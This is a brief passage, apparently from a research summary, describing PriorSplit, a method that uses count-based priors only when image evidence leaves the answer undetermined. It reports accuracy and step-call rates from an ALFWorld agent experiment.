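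Moving the order out of the weights isn't enough by itself, because readable text can override evidence too. When the researchers wrote the counts into the untrained model's prompt, it got only 9.1 per cent of the unusual cases right. PriorSplit avoids this by using the counts only when the pictures don't determine the answer. In ALFWorld, with the household's text turned into images, an agent completed 47.5 per cent of tasks when PriorSplit supplied hints about the next step, against 51.2 per cent when the self-distilled model did. However, PriorSplit needed to call the self-distilled model on only 8.7 per cent of steps.
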